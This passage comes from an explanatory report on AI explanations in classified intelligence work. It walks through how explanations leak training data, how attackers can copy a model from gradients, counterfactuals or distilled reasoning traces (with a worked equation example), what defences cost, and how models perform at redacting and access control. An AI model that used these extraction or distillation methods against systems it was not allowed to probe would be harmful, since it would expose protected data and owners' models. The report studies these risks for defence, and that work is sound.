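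Overlays on pictures carry a similar risk. Zhao and colleagues reconstructed private images more accurately when they had the overlay as well as the model's output. Removing a sensitive input may not keep it secret. Duddu and Boutet inferred people's race or sex from explanations of models that had never received either, because other inputs were correlated with race and sex. For the fuel plant, an agency might remove every mention of intercepted traffic, but the pattern in the remaining contributions might still show which buildings had intercepted traffic.

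### Copying the model

A copy of the model would let the plant's owner test changes to his building in private and keep the ones that lower the score. It could also help with the other attacks, since an attacker can query a copy without limit.

Gradient explanations are the quickest way to copy a model. The fuel-plant model's gradient is its list of weights, so a single explanation reveals 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and only the threshold remains unknown. Milli and colleagues described this weakness in 2019 and showed that it also applies to small neural networks. In one of their experiments, described by Oksuz and colleagues, a copy of a model that recognises handwritten digits reached 95 per cent accuracy after 10 gradient explanations, compared with 1,000 queries when only labels were available.

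Counterfactuals lead to the same place more slowly. Suppose an outsider knows that the model uses a weighted sum but does not know the weights *a*, *b* and *c* for heat, traffic and purchases, or the threshold *T*. He reads that the flag would lift if heat fell to 0.6, or if traffic fell to 0.3. Both points lie on the decision boundary, where the score equals the threshold, so each gives an equation:

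0.6*a* + 0.8*b* + 0.3*c* = *T*

0.9*a* + 0.3*b* + 0.3*c* = *T*

Subtracting the first from the second gives 0.3*a* = 0.5*b*, so traffic counts 0.6 times as much as heat. A third counterfactual, with heat at 0.75 and traffic at 0.55, would tell him nothing new, because it lies exactly halfway between the first two. He needs one in which purchases differ. If a counterfactual for another building puts the boundary at 0.8 for heat, 0.4 for traffic and 0.4 for purchases, he gets

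0.8*a* + 0.4*b* + 0.4*c* = *T*

and the three equations together give *b* = 0.6*a*, *c* = 0.4*a* and *T* = 1.2*a*. Setting *a* to 0.5 produces the agency's own rule. He can't tell that 0.5 is the right value, but it doesn't matter, because any positive value gives a rule that flags exactly the same buildings.

Copying real models takes more work. Aïvodji and colleagues used about 1,000 counterfactual queries to build a copy that agreed with the original on about 93 per cent of cases in a standard income dataset. Other researchers have used counterfactuals to copy decision trees exactly. For a larger image network, attackers with gradient explanations needed 2.5 million queries to reach an accuracy that took 20 million without them. Even the smaller number is far more than an owner trying to hide one building could send.

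Language models have no short list of weights to reveal, but a rival can copy much of their skill by distillation, which means collecting their answers to many questions and training another model to produce similar ones. Reasoning traces give the copy much more to learn from than answers alone, because they also show how the model divided up the problem, what it checked and where it changed course. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it had used about 800,000 examples, most of them reasoning traces from its own large model, to train much smaller models to reason well.

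This is one reason developers hide the traces. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024, it showed users a summary instead of the full trace and cited competitive advantage among its reasons. An agency that buys such a model may, like any other customer, be denied the full trace to protect a company's trade secret rather than a government secret. An agency that does have the trace has a further reason to protect it, because it may contain quotes from a secret document.

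Presidential policy now also addresses distillation. According to Bluhm (2026), in *NSPM-11 Elevates AI Security from Best Practice to National Security Requirement*, section 4(c) of the June memorandum directs leaders to secure advanced AI systems, including against "malicious distillation attacks". Bluhm was writing for HiddenLayer, which sells AI security, but The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster, protect models from China* also describes the order as protection against distillation, specifically by China. The White House addressed the memorandum to the Director of National Intelligence and the director of the CIA as well as to the Secretary of War, so intelligence agencies now have a presidential instruction to cite if they withhold a trace. The instruction is a good reason to keep a large collection of traces away from rivals, but not to deny a cleared analyst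 the single trace behind a flag she has to check, since nobody can distill a model from one example.

### What the defences cost

Differential privacy is the only defence here with a mathematical guarantee. It requires a procedure to give nearly the same results whether or not any one record is in the data. For any two datasets *D* and *D′* that differ by a single record, and any set of results *S*, a procedure *M* must satisfy

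P(*M*(*D*) is in *S*) ≤ *e*^ε × P(*M*(*D′*) is in *S*) + δ.

The number ε is the privacy loss, where smaller is better, and δ is a small allowance for cases where the limit fails. To limit a model's privacy loss, developers usually cap the influence of each record during training and then add random noise.

Under this definition, the share of training records that a membership inference attack can identify is at most *e*^ε times its false-alarm rate, plus δ. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent and an ε of 1, that limit is about 0.27 per cent, close to the 0.1 per cent that guessing would identify. At an ε of 8, *e*^ε is about 2,981, so the limit is above 100 per cent and the guarantee does not constrain the attack at that false-alarm rate.

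The losses add up over releases. If an agency publishes ten explanations and calculates each from the secret records with an ε of 0.5, the simplest rule gives a total of 5. The ceiling then rises from about 0.16 per cent for one explanation to about 15 per cent for all ten. More careful accounting gives a lower total, but it still grows. But if the agency trains the model with differential privacy and calculates the explanations only from the finished model, they add nothing to the loss, however many it releases. Oksuz and colleagues stress that the guarantee covers only the training records. It does not protect the building being explained or the model itself, so one gradient could still reveal the weights of a fuel-plant model trained this way.

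Ben Hmida and colleagues compared this kind of training with less demanding changes to the explanations. They adjusted the settings of some explanation methods, and for others they capped extreme values, deleted small ones and added noise. The table shows the share of training images their attack identified for the everyday photographs, again with a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent.

| Explanation method | Default | Changed explanations | Differentially private training |
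|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 4.88% | 0.34% | 0.70% |
| SHAP | 5.04% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| LIME | 10.26% | 0.12% | 0.00% |
| ProtoDash | 14.90% | 0.00% | 13.84% |
| Anchors | 45.44% | 14.16% | 41.79% |

SHAP estimates Shapley values, Anchors lists a small set of conditions that are enough to keep the output the same, and ProtoDash displays representative examples. Private training hardly reduced leakage from ProtoDash, perhaps because a tool that displays actual records bypasses any protection built into the model. Anchors still leaked badly too. The experiment used an ε of 8 for these photographs. The privacy guarantee at that setting allows even the Anchors result, so it does not ensure the low figures measured elsewhere in the column.

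Private training reduced the models' performance by 2.5 to 10 per cent, depending on the images. Changing the explanations did not affect the models, and the researchers estimated that it made the explanations at most 3.3 per cent less useful on average. This second figure is hard to trust. After finding that a measure of faithfulness gave erratic results, they measured usefulness by how little an explanation changed when the image changed slightly. By that measure, an explanation that was the same for every image would be perfect. Nobody tested whether the altered explanations would still lead an analyst to the right conclusion about the building.

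Coarser explanations are the simplest defence. If the agency rounds the traffic contribution of 0.24 to 0.2, an outsider who knows the weight can work out only that the reading was between 0.5 and 0.83. If the agency reports only "mainly heat", the outsider learns even less, but the analyst can no longer see how much the flag depends on the intercepts. In the *DeepLeak* tests, explaining an image in a few large patches likewise leaked less than explaining it in many small ones, but was less useful.

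Noise can fail if an attacker sees several noisy versions of the same explanation. If the agency adds a fresh random error, typically about 0.1, each time it reports the same contribution, someone who averages 100 versions reduces the typical error to 0.01. The agency can prevent this by choosing the error once and reusing it. Some kinds of noise also give little protection. In one extraction study reviewed by Oksuz and colleagues, altering the explanations changed the accuracy of the copies of the model by less than 0.7 percentage points. A defence that blurred only the model's confidence scores did little against attackers who used the explanations. About 87 per cent of the time, they could still rank a random training record as more likely to be in the training data than a random record from outside it.

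### How much of this applies to intelligence reports?

In most of these experiments, the attacker can send the model many inputs and read an explanation for each. But the plant's owner can at best obtain a few explanations of cases he did not choose, after an analyst has edited them.

Explanations by example are still dangerous in his hands. A single report that shows three confirmed plants "similar to this one" reveals three training records, which he can read without queries or mathematics, and further reports would reveal more. Shokri and colleagues recovered less than 2 per cent of the dog-and-fish pictures from 1,000 random inputs, even with ten examples shown each time, because random inputs look like noise. When they used ordinary pictures of dogs and fish, they recovered a significant part of the training data before the same examples began to repeat. A reader who collects reports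 on real buildings is in much the same position, even though he did not choose the buildings.

Simple scoring rules are also at risk, because one gradient gives the weights of any weighted sum, whoever chose the case. The owner also knows the truth about his own building, an advantage that the experiments mostly leave out. If he can estimate that its heat reading would be about 0.9, he can infer from a contribution of 0.45 that the weight is about 0.5. Counterfactuals are less of a threat as the number of inputs grows. Solving a rule with 500 inputs takes 500 independent counterfactuals, and some of those in a handful of reports may well be redundant, as the one halfway between the other two was.

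Membership inference works less well in practice than in laboratory tests. The attacker needs a copy of the record, the model's explanation of that record, and enough known cases to set a threshold. Even then, most of the records the attack picks out may not have been in the training data. Suppose a foreign service tests 10,000 letters, of which 100 were in the training data, with an attack that catches 5 per cent of those and has a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent. It will correctly identify about five letters and wrongly pick out about ten. In a laboratory test where half of the 10,000 letters came from the training data, the same attack would get about 250 right and five wrong. The foreign service might still act on its results, which could harm the people who wrote the ten letters it wrongly picked out.

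Copying a large neural network or distilling a language model takes thousands or millions of outputs, so these attacks need an insider or a shared system. On a shared system, the attacker can be an authorized user. If an agency lets a partner service submit its own buildings and read the explanations, the partner can do almost everything the civilian researchers did. Query limits help against the slower attacks, but Oksuz and colleagues point out that extraction with a few counterfactuals can look like normal use, and that an attacker can divide the queries among many accounts. A partner service with 50 analysts could ask each of them to submit a few buildings.

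Explanations pose a greater risk when a user can query the system but isn't allowed to see the model or its training data, as with an analyst outside the intercept compartment. An insider who can download the model or the data may not need explanations to infer them. Agencies can also expose training data by releasing a simplified version of the whole model to show how it works. In one study, such a version revealed more than the original model about which records were in the training data, and an agency can't limit queries to a version it has already released.

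Classified models could be more vulnerable than the civilian ones for two reasons. Intelligence data on subjects like proliferation is sparse, and small or unusual groups of records tended to leak the most. A foreign service can also save explanations for years, while most experiments end after a fixed number of queries. Most of the research concerns tables and images, with very little on language models, which agencies are now rushing to buy.

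Agencies could fill the gap themselves by using these attacks to test whether a model might reveal its classified data, a test that ICD 505 lacks. A chief AI officer could run the attacks on the agency's own explanations, once with full access to the system and once with only what a customer would read. A successful attack under the second condition would be a strong reason to restrict the explanation. Even if every attack failed, the explanation might still reveal classified data, because LIME also passed its first test.

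## How is one judgment explained to readers with different clearances?

American agencies wrote reports in several versions long before they had AI models to explain. Officials call the releasable part of a report a tearline because they can tear it off, literally or figuratively, and share it widely without the most sensitive parts (Aftergood, *DNI Directive Promotes Use of “Tearline” Documents*, 2012). In 2004, Congress told the president to ensure that agencies provide information in its "most shareable form" and gave tearlines as an example.

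Four directives from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) set most of the rules. None mentions AI, so applying them to a model's output takes some interpretation.

### The rules for writing in versions

ODNI's *Tearline Production and Dissemination* (ICD 209, 2012) requires a tearline to give the substance of a report without identifying sensitive sources, methods or operations. The tearline must carry fewer restrictions than the original and, when possible, a lower classification. A report marked ORCON, which lets the originating agency control who else sees it, must come with a tearline if it contains information about a threat. Finished analysis that draws on all kinds of sources is exempt. The report on the suspected fuel plant combines imagery, intercepts and purchase records, so a customs official who wanted a less classified version would probably have to ask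 for one.

ODNI's *Maximizing the Utility of Analytic Products* (ICD 208) asks analysts to plan for readers with different clearances before publishing. Analysts should find out what their customers need and what classification those customers can receive, then choose sources accordingly. If two reports contain similar information of similar credibility, analysts should use the one with the lower classification. ICD 208 also has the strictest rule on consistency, which is that a sanitized version must match the original in its facts, judgments, confidence levels and wording about probability.

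The ODNI directive *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products* (ICD 206) requires a numbered endnote for each source that a judgment depends on, and a description of the source's quality where that matters. It also strongly encourages a summary of which sources mattered most and where they agree or conflict. This summary is the closest thing in the older practice to a feature attribution, although an analyst writes it from her own understanding rather than calculating it. Sanitized versions should keep some sourcing if possible, but versions for the public omit all of it. The agency keeps the fully sourced report on file with its tearlines, so a cleared reviewer can later compare them.

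The fourth directive, ICD 710, is ODNI's *Classification and Control Markings System* (2009). It requires authors to mark each portion of a classified document separately, so that a later editor can see which portions to cut. Authors must use the lowest appropriate classification and decide separately whether to restrict distribution. NOFORN means that foreigners may not see a portion without the originator's permission. REL TO lists the countries that may see a portion. ICD 206 cites ICD 710 under a newer title, so some details of the 2009 text may have changed.

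### Sanitizing the fuel-plant report

Suppose the full report includes the table of contributions, the thermal image, details of the intercepts and the name of the trading firm that handled the owner's orders. An allied service needs a Secret version, and the government may also want to accuse the owner publicly.

The analyst starts with the markings. The heat reading is Secret, the traffic reading belongs to the intercept compartment, and the purchase records are unclassified, although the supplier's contract may limit who can see them. Figures that combine the readings are harder to mark. The total of 0.75 needs as much protection as the traffic reading, because subtracting the other contributions would reveal the traffic contribution. The counterfactual for heat also belongs in the compartment, because the heat level at which the flag lifts depends on how much the traffic contributed.

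She then removes the traffic contribution, the total, the weights, the threshold and the counterfactuals. ICD 209 lets her leave out compartmented information, anything that identifies a source, and information a foreign government supplied under restrictions. She generalizes details that would reveal how good the sensor is or when it was collecting. A stack two metres wide becomes "a large stack", and 2 a.m. on Tuesday becomes "this month". She changes the trading firm's name to "commercial records". For the public version, she replaces the Secret image with a commercial one, if she can find one that shows the same stack.

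Anyone who requests a tearline may suggest wording, but the agency that originated the information must approve it. The agency generally answers routine requests within seven days. It answers urgent requests, which must involve an imminent threat to Americans or the United States, within 24 hours. If it refuses, it must justify its decision, and the requester can appeal to the agency's head. Agency heads can take disputes to the Director of National Intelligence.

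Using a model makes it less clear which agency is the originator. One agency may have taken the thermal image, another intercepted the traffic and a third built the model, and all three have some claim over the score. ICD 209 provides for a joint meeting, chaired by the National Counterterrorism Center, to agree on the wording of certain terrorism reports, but it has no equivalent for reports on a suspected fuel plant. The version for allies must also satisfy foreign disclosure rules.

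After release, agency heads must tell tearline recipients when the assessment of a source's credibility changes. If engineers discover that the thermal sensor reads too high, the people who received only one sentence about heat need to know. They should also be told if an updated model no longer flags the building, though the directive covers only sources.

### Three versions of one explanation

The analyst judges that the building is "likely" a fuel plant and has moderate confidence in that judgment. Probability words describe the chance that a judgment is true, while confidence describes how good the evidence behind it is. A fully cleared reader might receive this version, which is Top Secret, in the intercept compartment and NOFORN:

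> The building is likely a missile-fuel plant (moderate confidence). An AI model scored it 0.75, above the threshold of 0.6. Heat contributed 0.45, intercepted traffic 0.24 and purchases 0.06. A thermal image from 2 a.m. on Tuesday shows a hot exhaust stack two metres wide. An old survey lists a glassworks here, which would also run hot, but communications around the site closely resemble those at known plants.

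The second version is Secret and releasable to named allies:

> The building is likely a missile-fuel plant (moderate confidence). An AI model flagged it, and an analyst reviewed the flag. Thermal imagery from this month shows a large, hot exhaust stack. The owner's purchases match fuel production only weakly. An old survey lists a glassworks here, which would also run hot, but other reporting makes that less likely.

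The third is unclassified:

> The building is likely a missile-fuel plant (moderate confidence). An AI model helped identify it. A commercial thermal image shows a hot exhaust stack, which would also fit a glassworks, and the owner has bought some materials used to make fuel. The judgment also relies on information that the government is not releasing.

Each lower version includes its last sentence because readers could otherwise be misled about what the judgment rests on. They would see only evidence that fits a glassworks about as well as a fuel plant, and nothing to explain why the analyst wrote "likely". However, the owner also learns from that sentence that the agency has other evidence. The originator might also refuse to release any public version, because the first sentence alone would alert the owner that he is under suspicion.

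| What the reader wants to check | Fully cleared | Secret, releasable | Unclassified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do the contributions add up to the score? | Yes | No | No |
| Is the building really hot? | Yes, from the original image | Only if the image comes with the report | Yes, from the commercial image |
| Could it be a glassworks? | Can weigh the traffic against the survey | Can look for other evidence about the site | Can look for other evidence about the site |
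| How strong is the purchase evidence? | Can see the reading and the records | Knows only that it is weak | Can search public trade records |
| How often is the model wrong? | Only if test results are attached | No | No |

Readers of the lower versions can still test the claim about the building. An ally with an embassy nearby could send someone to look for deliveries of sand, and might learn more than the analyst knows. But nothing these readers receive shows how the model reached its score or how often it is wrong, so they can't test the model itself.

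### Can open evidence replace secret evidence?

In *Radical Transparency in Intelligence Operations*, written for MITRE, a non-profit that works for the US government, Neubauer (2021) argues that agencies should do this kind of substitution much more often. His main example is Bellingcat's investigation of the 2018 poisoning of the former Russian officer Sergei Skripal in England. The investigative website identified the suspects from passport photographs, hotel and car-rental records, phone records and surveillance footage, and published its evidence for anyone to check. He adds that machine learning can already search commercial satellite images for ships and construction work. He concludes that agencies should not classify sources and methods that are in wide public use.

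The rules now make such evidence easier to cite. In December 2024, ODNI issued a standard for citing public and commercial information, replacing a 2017 document that was not public. Federal News Network reported that the new standard also covers AI-generated material, including the output of models that sort items into categories. The standard is unclassified, so agencies can use it to train allied analysts too.

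Open evidence would work less well for the fuel plant than it did for the poisoning, because Bellingcat was investigating a known crime, while the agency is trying to pick out one building from thousands. If 100 industrial buildings in the region run as hot as this one, a commercial thermal image would only narrow the search to those 100. The analyst knew which building to photograph only because of a flag that relied partly on intercepts, and the agency can't explain that in the public version.

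Evidence can also look more independent than it is. The purchase records in the unclassified version had already contributed 0.06 to the score, so they can't confirm the flag the way a new source would. The commercial image independently checks the heat reading but not the traffic reading. Ordering an image of a single address may also reveal to the satellite company where the agency is looking. Using pictures already in the company's archive and buying images of a wide area at once would reveal less.

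### What models change

An editor can cut the paragraph on intercepts from an ordinary report and the paragraph on imagery will still make sense, but the numbers in an attribution depend on one another. In the full table, heat has 60 per cent of the credit. If the analyst deletes traffic and recalculates the percentages, heat has 0.45 out of 0.51, or 88 per cent, and a Secret reader would conclude that the flag was almost entirely about heat. If she keeps the original 60 and 8 per cent, the reader can work out that another input supplied the missing 32 per cent.

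The problem is worse when inputs interact. A different model might score a building 1 if both heat and traffic are high and 0 otherwise. When both are high, Shapley values give each input 0.5, even though high heat alone would have scored 0. Heat gets credit only because traffic is also high, so even the figure that looks releasable carries information about the secret input.

The agency could get around this by running a second model on releasable inputs only. If it scales the weights for heat and purchases proportionally so that they add up to 1, the building scores 0.51 ÷ 0.7, or about 0.73. The Secret reader can then have a complete and faithful explanation of that score, but the score comes from a different model. A glassworks with the same heat and purchases but a traffic reading of only 0.1 would score 0.54 on the full model, too low to be flagged. On the reduced model it would score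 0.73, the same as the fuel plant.

Probability wording can also reveal protected information. Suppose allies know from past cases that heat and purchases like these mean a fuel plant only 30 per cent of the time, and then read that a plant is "likely", meaning 55 to 80 per cent. To get from 30 per cent to that range, the withheld evidence must have multiplied the odds by roughly three to nine, so the allies can estimate how strong it is. ICD 208 requires the wording to match, so the analyst can't hide this by writing "possibly" in the allies' version and has to either accept the leak or withhold the judgment.

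If a model flags 200 buildings a day and each needs two lower-classification versions, reviewing each day's versions at 15 minutes apiece would take 100 hours. The deadlines in ICD 209 are written for people who request tearlines one report at a time, though the directive also calls for machine-readable markings that support automated distribution. An agency could instead approve a set of phrases in advance, for example "a strong heat source" for any reading above 0.8, and let software choose among them. Reviewers would then see only the unusual cases. But if a phrase appeared only when intercepts contributed to a judgment, readers would soon work out that it meant intercepts had been used.

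### When the model itself holds secrets

Under ICD 505, the default classification of a model's outputs depends on whether officials think the model could reveal its classified data. In *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control*, Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues at Microsoft (2025) propose a stricter rule that doesn't depend on estimating that risk. They argue that people should get access to a model trained on sensitive documents only if they are allowed to read all of those documents, because filters and privacy-preserving training reduce leaks but can't rule them out.

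The drawback is that better training data can mean fewer users. Suppose the agency has records on 2,000 buildings, 500 of which depend on compartmented intercepts, and 300 analysts with Secret access, 20 of whom can also enter the compartment. A model trained on all 2,000 records can serve only those 20 analysts, while one trained on the other 1,500 records can serve all 300. Bhatt and colleagues suggest choosing the combination with the largest product of documents and users. Here that is the smaller set of records, with a product of 450,000 compared with 40,000 for the full set. But this measure treats every record as equally useful, and the model might need the 500 intercept records to distinguish fuel plants from glassworks.

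An agency could also train a separate model for each access level. *DOMBA* (2024) found that this can make the models much less useful, because each level has too little data. It proposes combining two models trained on different restricted data, averaging their estimates so that the result stays close to the lower one. The combined model then can't easily reveal information that only one of the two has learned. *Role-Aware Language Models for Secure and Contextualized Access Control in Organizations* (2025) describes an approach that needs fewer resources, which keeps one shared model and switches in a small set of extra weights for each access level. *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) adjusts the shared model's internal activity to suit each class of user, with no extra training.

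A model may be a sensitive method even if it was trained on no secret information. ICD 710 requires special markings for information derived from especially sensitive "analytical processes" as well as from sensitive sources. An agency could therefore restrict an explanation that shows how the model combined records, even if all the records were commercial.

A model that looks up documents before it answers may draw on sources with different classifications. *ACE* (2025), a security design for applications built on language models, sets out the cautious rule that output "contaminated" by several security classes must follow the stricter policy. Suppose a model reads a Secret imagery report and a compartmented intercept report, then writes four sentences. A human author could mark three of them Secret because she knows where each came from. But the model might have used the intercept to decide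 which features of the image to mention, so under the cautious rule all four sentences go into the compartment.

It is safer to keep the intercept report away from the model when the reader isn't cleared for it. In *Privacy Conductor*, Thornton, Pritom and colleagues (2026) place a gate with fixed rules between the model and the files. The gate compares the reader's role and assignments with a label on each document, and the wording of the request has no effect. The model then can't disclose a document it didn't receive. *Permit* (2026) points out, however, that filters in general offer limited guarantees about how a model uses the information they let through.

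The gate also creates a conflict with ICD 208. If an analyst writes the full version and then cuts it down, the judgment stays the same but a secret may remain. A system can avoid this by writing each version from only the documents its reader may see, but it may then reach a different conclusion. Without intercepts, for example, it might reasonably conclude that the building is a glassworks. As a workable compromise, the analyst could set the judgment, probability and confidence once, and the system could write only the supporting evidence for each clearance level. The system would then have to indicate when that evidence is too weak to support the judgment by itself.

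These questions will become more pressing if agencies start to share models. The White House memorandum NSPM-11 gave the Director of National Intelligence, the Secretaries of War and Energy and the head of the NSA until October 3, 2026 to start joint exchanges of AI data and models "accessible across multiple enclaves". Enclaves are separate networks with their own security controls. There seems to be no public confirmation that the exchanges have begun. Small Wars Journal described them as an attempt to close the gap between the models available to the public and those available to national security staff, and warned that they would need sustained resources and cooperation between agencies.

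The memorandum doesn't explain how to classify a shared model. Moving a model from an unclassified network to a secret one is fairly easy because it brings no secrets with it, but moving it to a less classified network exposes whatever users can extract from it about its training data. If agencies send a common model upward and train it further on each network, the copies will become different, and the Secret copy may not flag a building that the Top Secret copy flags. By the same date, agencies also had to submit standard methods for testing AI "at appropriate classification levels", which could include tests for whether users can extract training data.

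### Can a model write the lower versions?

Using machines to write sanitized versions would ease the backlog, but published error rates are high. The tests mostly use civilian documents, and none covers explanations of classified models.

The first step is to mark each document, and models are better at judging how sensitive a document is than at deciding who should read it. Thornton and colleagues asked six language models, in seven configurations, to label 105 synthetic documents, most of them from a medical clinic. The models chose the right level of sensitivity for 78 to 86 per cent of the documents. They did much worse at listing which roles should have access, and the weakest got the list right for only 23 per cent. Labelling the same documents five times with an identical request changed between 13 and 124 of the 2,520 access decisions, depending on the configuration. This makes sense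 because a model can find evidence of a document's sensitivity in the text, but not which staff an organization has decided to trust. Access to an intelligence compartment depends on the same kind of decision.

Results are similar with real government labels. Zainab, Khalid and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Classical and Transformer-Based Models for Document Sensitivity Classification*, trained fairly small, older models on 16,000 diplomatic cables published by WikiLeaks to predict whether US officials had restricted them. The best model was right 89 per cent of the time but missed about 13 per cent of the restricted cables. A simpler model's accuracy fell from 99 to 86 per cent once the researchers removed leftover classification markings, which it had evidently relied on instead of the content. An agency testing a tool on its own archive could easily leave such markings in and overestimate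 the tool's accuracy. The models also learned to reproduce officials' decisions, and officials may have restricted many cables unnecessarily.

Removing the secrets is harder still. For *RedacBench*, Jeon, Kim and Shin (2026) gave models a written security policy and 514 texts, including 136 government emails, and counted the facts that a reader could still infer afterwards. The results for one model, GPT-5-mini, show the trade-off:

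| Method | Sensitive facts removed | Harmless facts kept |
|---|---|---|
| Masking words and phrases | 41.8% | 75.8% |
| Rewriting once | 63.4% | 57.2% |
| Rewriting twice | 80.9% | 37.6% |

The last row has the highest removal rate in the study, but about one in five sensitive facts still survived, and nearly two-thirds of the harmless ones were lost. A Secret version of the fuel-plant report made this way could easily omit the glassworks and still hint at the intercepts. Jeon and colleagues tested models from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

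What a model removes from a report depends heavily on its instructions. *A SoK for SoCs* (2026) describes a test in which researchers planted private details in a cybersecurity incident report and had three models prepare it for sharing. The models removed too much when the prompt put privacy first and leaked private details when it put usefulness first. Under the second prompt, all three missed the same three internal network addresses. If an agency used one model to check another's work, both might therefore miss the same secret.

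People are also an imperfect standard. *RedactionBench* (Brynjólfsson, Jayakrishnan and colleagues, 2026) tested the removal of personal data. Its 85 human participants agreed with the benchmark on 89.4 per cent of the details it classed as always requiring removal, but on only 47.7 per cent of those that depended on context. On the documents that both people and models redacted, the leading models averaged 0.81 and the people 0.77, where 1 is a perfect score. The researchers work for A10 Networks, which sells network security. If their result carried over to intelligence, which is a large assumption, a human reviewer would not catch everything a model missed.

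Checking permissions in a separate step can help a model withhold restricted information. Klisura, Khoury and colleagues (2025), in *Role-Conditioned Refusals*, asked small or older models to answer database questions only for users with the right permissions. When GPT-4o-mini did everything in one step, it refused 71 per cent of the requests it should have refused on one set of questions. Adding a second step that checked each query against the policy raised this to 86 per cent. But with worked examples in the prompt, the extra check sometimes made the results worse, and every system became less reliable as the policies grew longer and more complex. Agencies could avoid some of these errors by using fixed rules to decide what each reader may see and giving the model only approved material to summarize.

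## When does a sanitized explanation become misleading?

Every sanitized explanation leaves something out, and a reader who knows this can allow for it. An explanation becomes misleading when it gives the reader a false idea of what raised the flag or how strong the evidence is, even if every sentence in it is true.

### Leaving out, blurring and substituting

An editor can leave out a reason she may not release, state it more vaguely, or replace it with another reason. For the suspected fuel plant, the secret reason is the intercepted traffic, which contributed 0.24 of the score of 0.75. The editor could write only about heat and purchases. She could call the traffic "other reporting", as the version for allies does. Or she could write, "The government identified the building from its owner's purchases of materials used to make fuel."

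Suppose the public version gives only that last reason. The owner did buy such materials, and the model did count them, but they contributed 0.06. Even the highest possible purchase reading would contribute 0.2, a third of the threshold, and the model would have flagged the building without any purchases.

Readers of this version will think the case rests on purchases, so they will check the wrong thing. If the owner produces invoices showing that the materials went to a paint factory, a journalist may conclude that the case no longer holds, although the flag would stand. If engineers discover that the thermal sensor was faulty and the true heat reading is 0.2, the score drops to 0.40 and the flag disappears, but these readers have no reason to change their minds.

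Leaving out a reason is less misleading if the editor marks the omission, as the analyst's unclassified version did. Without the mark, readers would wrongly assume that heat and purchases alone had been enough to raise the flag.

A vague phrase is safe only if it doesn't suggest something false. Calling an intercept "other reporting" is accurate, but calling it "a source in the area" suggests an informant, and the reader may start to wonder about that person's motives. Vague reasons can also be hard to check. *A Review of the Drug Enforcement Administration's Use of Administrative Subpoenas* (2019), by the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General, describes how agents requesting phone records had to show why they suspected a number. They picked a generic source, such as a confidential informant, from a drop-down list and typically added no more than one conclusory sentence. Auditors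 mainly confirmed that each request had an entry from the list, so they learned almost nothing about whether the suspicion was justified.

### Cover for the codebreakers

During the Second World War, Britain read many German and Italian ciphers and called the resulting intelligence Ultra. The secret was valuable because the Germans could have secured their ciphers if they had confirmed that Britain was reading them. Hinsley (1993) described the precautions that protected it in *The Influence of ULTRA in the Second World War*. He had worked at Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre, and later became the official historian of British intelligence in the war.

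Before British forces attacked a supply ship bound for North Africa, an aircraft or submarine had to sight it and send a signal that the enemy would intercept. According to Hinsley, the Germans and Italians concluded that Britain had 400 submarines in the Mediterranean, when it had 25, and a huge reconnaissance force on Malta, where it had three aeroplanes. The sightings were real, but they weren't how the British had found the ships. An agency could do the same with the fuel plant by buying a commercial thermal image after the flag and presenting it as the discovery.

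Atlantic convoys kept avoiding German submarines, and sightings couldn't explain why. So the British spread a story about radar that could detect a submerged submarine from hundreds of miles away. A German inquiry into the security of the ciphers blamed the radar.

The cover stories also misled people on Britain's own side. Codes and Ciphers' *Virtual Wartime Bletchley Park* notes that the first decrypts left Bletchley disguised as "Agent reports". The official summary of the naval victory at Cape Matapan in March 1941 credited air reconnaissance and left out the decrypts, according to World War II Today's *Italian Fleet ambushed off Cape Matapan* (2026). Hinsley (1992) explained in a lecture that wartime reports and the standard histories had included the effects of Ultra without acknowledging it, because the writers either didn't know about it or couldn't mention it.

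It is harder to show that the secrecy led to bad decisions. Deutsch's *The Historical Impact of Revealing The Ultra Secret* repeats a claim that Hugh Dowding, who led Fighter Command in the Battle of Britain, lost his job because he couldn't cite Ultra to his critics. But Hinsley found no substance in claims that Ultra had been of any use in that battle. The case of Arthur Harris, who led Bomber Command, is more persuasive. He wasn't cleared for Ultra and received some of its content without the source. The historian Frederick Taylor argues that this affected his attitude to orders to bomb oil plants, which he dismissed as a "panacea". Omitting the source made strong evidence look weak. Hinsley thought that a more forceful attack on Germany's oil might have shortened the war if nobody had disputed the significance of the intelligence.

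An officer who receives an unexplained order at least knows that he hasn't seen the reasons. For his own officers, Churchill preferred giving no explanation to giving a cover story. In September 1941 he complained that too many people were receiving a summary of decrypts about German fuel ships, and suggested limiting it to the three commanders-in-chief. He wrote that they "can give orders without giving reasons," as quoted by the International Churchill Society (2013).

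### Rebuilt drug cases

The US Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) and its partner agencies used a similar method, called parallel construction, to protect programs that searched large collections of phone records. One was Hemisphere, in which a telephone company analyzed records of billions of calls. Agents had instructions to keep the results out of affidavits and official files, and to obtain the same information again another way. They might send a phone company a new subpoena for the numbers the program had picked out. The resulting evidence was genuine, but the file didn't show why the agent had asked about those numbers.

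Inter Press Service describes a cruder version, in which officials told local police to find a reason to stop a particular vehicle, perhaps in a routine traffic stop, and then said the drugs were found because of the stop.

The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General saw nothing inherently wrong with re-creating evidence, and compared it to confirming a confidential tip by ordinary investigation. It was more worried about prosecutors, who must work out what the defence is entitled to see. According to the DEA's training materials, agents could not share some of the results with prosecutors. The DEA denied using parallel construction to get around disclosure duties, but the office did not test that denial. Truthout relayed a more damaging report from Reuters that agents concealed the origins of cases from defence lawyers, and sometimes from prosecutors and judges.

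Human Rights Watch, cited in The Intercept (2018), says the methods the government hid this way may include illegal ones. Sarah St. Vincent, who wrote the group's report, told Reason in *Federal Agencies May Be Regularly Hiding Surveillance Methods in Criminal Cases* that judges who don't know how investigators gathered evidence can't consider whether the method was constitutional. Parallel construction differs from the Mediterranean flights mainly because it could mislead the people responsible for checking the government, whereas the flights were meant to fool an enemy.

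Describing inspections prompted by an AI model as "routine" would also hide the model's mistakes. Suppose a model flags 100 lorries, customs officers stop them all for "routine" inspections, and five contain illegal chemicals. Only those five cases reach court, so the inspections look well judged, and nobody outside the agency learns that the model was wrong about the other 95 lorries.

### When the tool supplies the false reason

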